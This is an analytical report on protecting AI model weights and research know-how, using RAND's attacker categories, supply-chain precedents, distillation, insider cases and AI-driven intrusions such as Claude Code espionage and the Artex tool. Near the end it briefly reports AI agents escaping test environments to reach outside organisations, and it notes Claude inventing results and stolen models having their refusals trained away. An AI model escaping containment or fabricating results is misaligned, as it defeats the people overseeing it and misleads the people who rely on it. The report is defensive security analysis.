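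Security companies link Aurora to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable. It found that the group, which has ties to China, forged login tokens with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had not. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for business and government email too. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. State Department staff noticed before Microsoft did, through an alert based on a log that Microsoft provided only to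 customers who paid extra. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, including an insider and a quantum computer, and nine months later still did not know how or when it had happened.

### How well the victims match an AI developer

Of all the victims in RAND's precedents, these look most like AI developers. They are commercial companies with thousands of connected machines, and they depend on software they did not write. Google and Microsoft are now AI developers, and AI companies buy from several of the other victims. According to Bing, the attackers in the SolarWinds case breached some technology companies only to reach other targets.

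RAND gives these scores to the attack vectors that the cases illustrate:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | One of RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products and services the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SolarWinds |
| Outside code built into the company's own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Malicious open-source packages |
| Deliberate tampering with machine learning software or hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | PyTorch |
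| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Theft of US government personnel records |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Forged tokens in the SolarWinds case |
| Intentional backdoors in security products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Crypto AG |

Criminals have carried out supply chain attacks with far less effort than SolarWinds took, which makes the score of 4 for OC3 more plausible than it may look beside that case. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into the login company Okta through one of Okta's vendors. RAND writes that this gave the group access to 366 companies, but that was Okta's early estimate of how many customers might be affected. Okta later concluded that the group had entered the accounts of only two. The case is evidence that a small group can get into a supplier, but much weaker evidence that it can then get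 into any customer it chooses.

The PyTorch case is closer to AI, because many AI developers use PyTorch, a free software library, to build and train models. In December 2022 somebody published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch's test version. For five days, people who installed the test version could get the malicious package instead of the real component. It collected passwords, login keys and files from the user's home folder and sent them out, but it skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes. It could have stolen a key to a server that held model weights, but the size limit would have kept it from taking the weights themselves.

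RAND reported in 2026 that experts considered attacks through software suppliers feasible even for OC1, which had scored 1 in the 2024 report. The two results are hard to compare because the experts in the later report were considering research know-how, which is stored on many more computers than weights are. They also judged each attack only as feasible or not, and RAND converted their combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts considered an attack feasible rather than that it would usually succeed.

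Customers can guard against tampered updates by delaying them, but this also delays fixes for real flaws. RAND's 2026 report suggests that, from the third of its five security levels, companies keep outside software at fixed versions they have checked, which would have delayed the SolarWinds update. In early 2021, while officials were still investigating SolarWinds, hackers with ties to China's Ministry of State Security were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. GAO notes that they could leave behind tools that kept working after the victim installed the patch, so a company that patched late could remain compromised.

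At the fourth level, RAND adds reproducible builds, which let two people compile the same source code separately and get identical files. This would have exposed the swapped file in Orion, because a clean copy of the source would have produced a different program. But the comparison requires the source code, which SolarWinds's customers did not have. An AI company can check its own software and open-source packages this way, but for most commercial products it has to trust the vendor.

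### Research know-how fits better than weights

The attackers in these cases mostly took small amounts of data. The SolarWinds attackers copied emails, documents and certificates from their victims, and Microsoft said they had also downloaded some of its source code. The Aurora attackers went after source code, and Storm-0558 used a stolen key to get emails in 2023. Even at 100 kilobytes each, the 60,000 emails taken from the State Department would total only 6 gigabytes, or 0.3 percent of the size of a two-terabyte model.

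RAND's July 2026 report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers assets more like these. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way of training them. RAND lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 are carried over from the report on weights and six are new. The new ones include reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder and coaxing secrets out of them at a conference.

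A company can keep its weights on a few servers, and RAND's benchmark already forbids storing them on laptops at SL2. It can't confine its insights this way, because the same training method may exist in code, a design document, a chat between colleagues and the memories of the people who use it. RAND's main defence for insights is therefore to divide the research into compartments, so that no single person or computer has all of it. A company may choose different security levels for its weights and its insights.

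RAND writes that the lessons of SolarWinds and Crypto AG "apply equally" to insights, though they arguably apply better to insights than to weights. Someone who copied an AI company's email, documents and source code, as these attackers did elsewhere, would already have much of its research. Staying inside for months would be even more useful, because the attacker would keep getting new ideas as the old ones lost value. RAND cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

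The match is still incomplete. The experts RAND consulted for the 2026 report worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely and spies who befriend them, and these cases provide little evidence about that risk. Stolen insights are also harder to use than stolen weights, which a thief can run almost immediately. To get anything from a stolen training method, a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers.

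For weight security, the precedents are most useful as evidence of how attackers get into a network and stay there. An attacker with nine months inside a network could copy two terabytes at about 0.7 megabits a second, slower than most home internet connections, if nothing limited or flagged the transfer. The forged tokens make a thief look like an ordinary employee, so the thief can download the weights if employees can. At SL3, where even authorised staff can't read the weights directly, a forged token might let the thief use the model but not copy it.

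A developer that rents its servers also depends on keys it does not control. The Cyber Safety Review Board points out that whoever has a valid signing key can give themselves access to anything the key covers. In 2023 the key covered email, but cloud companies use similar keys to control access to stored files. A developer can protect itself by encrypting the weights with a key the cloud company does not have, although the machines that run the model still have to decrypt them.

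## Espionage against AI companies and intrusions carried out by AI

The attackers in RAND's precedents mostly took emails, source code and personnel records. RAND's only examples of leaked models, Meta's Llama and one from Mistral, did not involve state operations. AI developers have since become targets. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that the security company CrowdStrike had linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 percent of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies, and that AI assets were a particular target.

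That figure is a count of attacks, not thefts. None of the main cases known by December 2026 is a confirmed state theft of a frontier model's weights. A successful theft could easily stay secret, though, because the thief would run the model privately and the developer would still have its own copy. The known losses from AI developers are mostly documents and their models' answers.

### Copying a model through its answers

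Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers so that it imitates the original. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), reports that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies bought access much as other customers do, but they used resellers that hid the buyers' locations, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions.

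The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, but they don't say that it ordered the campaigns. Some of their details also seem to conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out before August 2025, and DeepSeek had already released R1 and V3 by then. The agencies may have meant later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These oddities don't cast much doubt on the main finding, but the lists don't reliably show which data went into which model.

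In 2024 RAND gave distillation a feasibility score of 2 for OC4 operations and 3 for OC5, meaning it thought even the most capable states had only about an even chance of success. Six companies now appear to have done it repeatedly. The data was probably cheap. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers is $15 per million tokens, so ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, not counting the cost of training a model on them. That is well within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation.

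Whether RAND's scores were too low depends on what counts as success. A distilled model has different weights from the original and may lack some of its abilities. The agencies describe the campaigns as an attempt to close a gap with American models, so they are not claiming that anyone has made a perfect copy. Distillation may still deserve a 2 or a 3 if the goal is to get everything the original can do, but it seems to deserve a higher score if the goal is to build a strong model more cheaply.

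Isolating the weights does little to prevent distillation, which uses the answers that the developer itself sends to customers. Ten billion tokens are about 40 gigabytes of text. The agencies recommend that companies look for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and that companies share their findings with each other. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, though an honest customer with a large job could be mistaken for a distiller and receive altered answers too.

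### Insiders

Stealing the weights themselves requires access that customers lack but some employees may have. RAND's precedents for insiders include two American spies the FBI arrested in 2001. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed secrets to Cuba for about 16 years. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. Both worked for agencies that vet their staff more closely than companies usually do. But Montes memorised documents at work and typed them up at home. That method would work for research ideas but not for terabytes of weights.

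Hanjuan Jin, another of RAND's examples, was a software engineer at Motorola. In 2007 customs officers at a Chicago airport found her with more than 1,000 company documents and a one-way ticket to China. A judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that she meant to benefit the Chinese government.

The closest case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was at work. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Even at a megabyte each, the pages would total about 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model.

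In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Officials think the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) reports that the suspect is a Saudi national who joined OpenAI in 2025. Neither the charge nor the engineer's nationality shows that a government was involved. If the accusation is true, the target was research know-how, such as new training methods, because a recorder can capture conversations but not model weights.

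Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of a leading AI company has 50 employees whom they could be 98 percent sure would not steal the weights. If a company had 50 people it could each trust to that degree, the chance that none of them would steal the weights would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. With ten people, it would be 82 percent. For a 90 percent chance with 50 people, the company would have to be 99.8 percent sure of each.

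The 98 percent is Nevo's guess at how well one person can know another, not a measurement of how often employees steal. If 2 percent of trusted staff were thieves, a company with 1,000 trusted employees would have 20 thieves, and more cases like Ding's would probably have come to light. His calculation also assumes that each person decides independently whether to steal. The calculation is still a good argument for reducing the number of people who can read the weights, as RAND's SL3 benchmark does.

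AI companies have begun to take spies more seriously. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community, partly to monitor its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. RAND considers criminals incapable of placing a spy this way. Some of the applicants may only want the salary, though. North Korea, for instance, has placed many remote IT workers at American companies to earn money.

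### How well the leading companies protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. In a later version of the Reuters story, AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, and that the company limits what it discloses about its defences to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI and RAND had not responded to Reuters.

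A reviewer without access could miss defences that a company keeps secret, or give it credit for measures that don't work as described. But Anthropic's own statements support the more important conclusion that it can't yet keep out a determined state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August risk report in which Anthropic called sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop them.

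The remaining dispute is therefore whether the companies have fully reached SL3, which is supposed to stop criminal gangs and individual insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they have not. She thinks they would need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Those measures could slow the companies' research, which helps explain why neither has adopted them in full.

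### Intrusions carried out by AI

How well the security levels work depends on how accurately RAND describes the attackers they are meant to stop. RAND categorizes attackers on the assumption that a stronger attack takes more people, time and money, which was reasonable when people did nearly all the work.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. If AI did the same share of a 100-person OC4 operation, the operation might need only 10 to 20 people, not many more than the ten in OC3.

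The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic saw the operation through its own product and would have missed work the hackers did elsewhere, such as choosing targets or reading what they stole. Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes invented results, including login details that didn't work. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Some security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces others would need to check its account.

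In July 2026, suspected Chinese hackers ran eight AI agents against Taiwanese government systems for four days. The Israeli security company Dream found that the agents had mapped 21 systems, stolen data and changed tactics on their own when blocked. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) describes this as apparently the first fully autonomous hacking operation against a government. Google says it has not seen attackers run a completely automated campaign, according to The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*. The disagreement may partly be over the word "autonomous", since a person still had to choose the target and start the agents.

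Another tool, Artex, made this kind of automation available to almost anyone. A Chinese engineer released it for free in August 2026 for defenders to use, but hackers adapted it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports the FBI's warning that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once, and that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The engineer removed the code in October, but copies still circulate.

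US officials think hackers with ties to China used Artex to get into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The *Jerusalem Post*'s headline called the CIA and FBI systems classified, but the *New York Times*, which broke the story, described the CIA one as an unclassified system for analysing open sources, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). SL5 asks for protection comparable to that of classified systems, so a breach of an unclassified system is no evidence that AI can get past that level of protection.

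Artex typically tries known flaws that the target has not patched. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, said that Artex's users give up stealth and depth for speed. That approach is poorly suited to stealing two terabytes of weights, which may require an attacker to stay unnoticed for weeks or months. Amazon executives told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, that such tools can leave recognisable traces, even though attackers who use them move quickly and blend in.

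Artex uses outside models rather than its own, according to Constantin, so its users should benefit whenever a better model comes out. Developers can train their models to refuse to help with intrusions, but that won't stop someone who has stolen a model's weights and trained the refusals away, and who could then use that model to help steal the next one.

### Whether people and dollars still measure an attacker

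If a model could break into a well-protected company network for $200 in running costs, the attack would use a fifth of an OC1 amateur's budget and one fifty-thousandth of OC4's $10 million. The $200 would exclude what the developer spent to build the model. RAND similarly counts the infrastructure that states have built up separately from the budget of any one operation. An amateur who rents a frontier model has a large advantage funded by someone else.

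RAND could therefore keep its categories, of which its July 2026 report on research know-how still uses five, and add access to a capable model to the resources attackers in each category start with. But amateurs (OC1) and criminal gangs (OC3) can often rent the same models, so the difference between them would shrink. The number of attempts would also matter more, because an amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five attempts at $200 each.

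Some intrusions by AI can't be classified by the attacker's headcount and budget, because nobody staffed or funded them as attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed such cases, in which agents escaped from a test environment and reached other organisations, according to The National CIO Review. The closest match is probably the insider in OC3, because a developer's own agents already work inside its network.

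AI changes remote hacking much more than it does other kinds of espionage. Of the nine attack vectors that RAND scores as out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but not for states, seven need someone on site or influence over a company. A model can't break into a data centre, plant a recorder in a conference room, or secretly own a supplier for 48 years, as the CIA did with Crypto AG. It could help recruit an insider by drafting messages to employees, or coach an applicant with a false identity through a video interview.

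Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. Experts cited in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security measures can largely control the threat from AI agents. More than 100 signatories of an August open letter were more worried and warned of a "limited window" to prepare (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

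Both views are plausible. Patching promptly would stop much of what Artex does, since Artex relies mostly on known flaws. But a company has to test each fix and install it on every affected machine, which can take weeks. Finding flaws faster does not by itself shorten that work.
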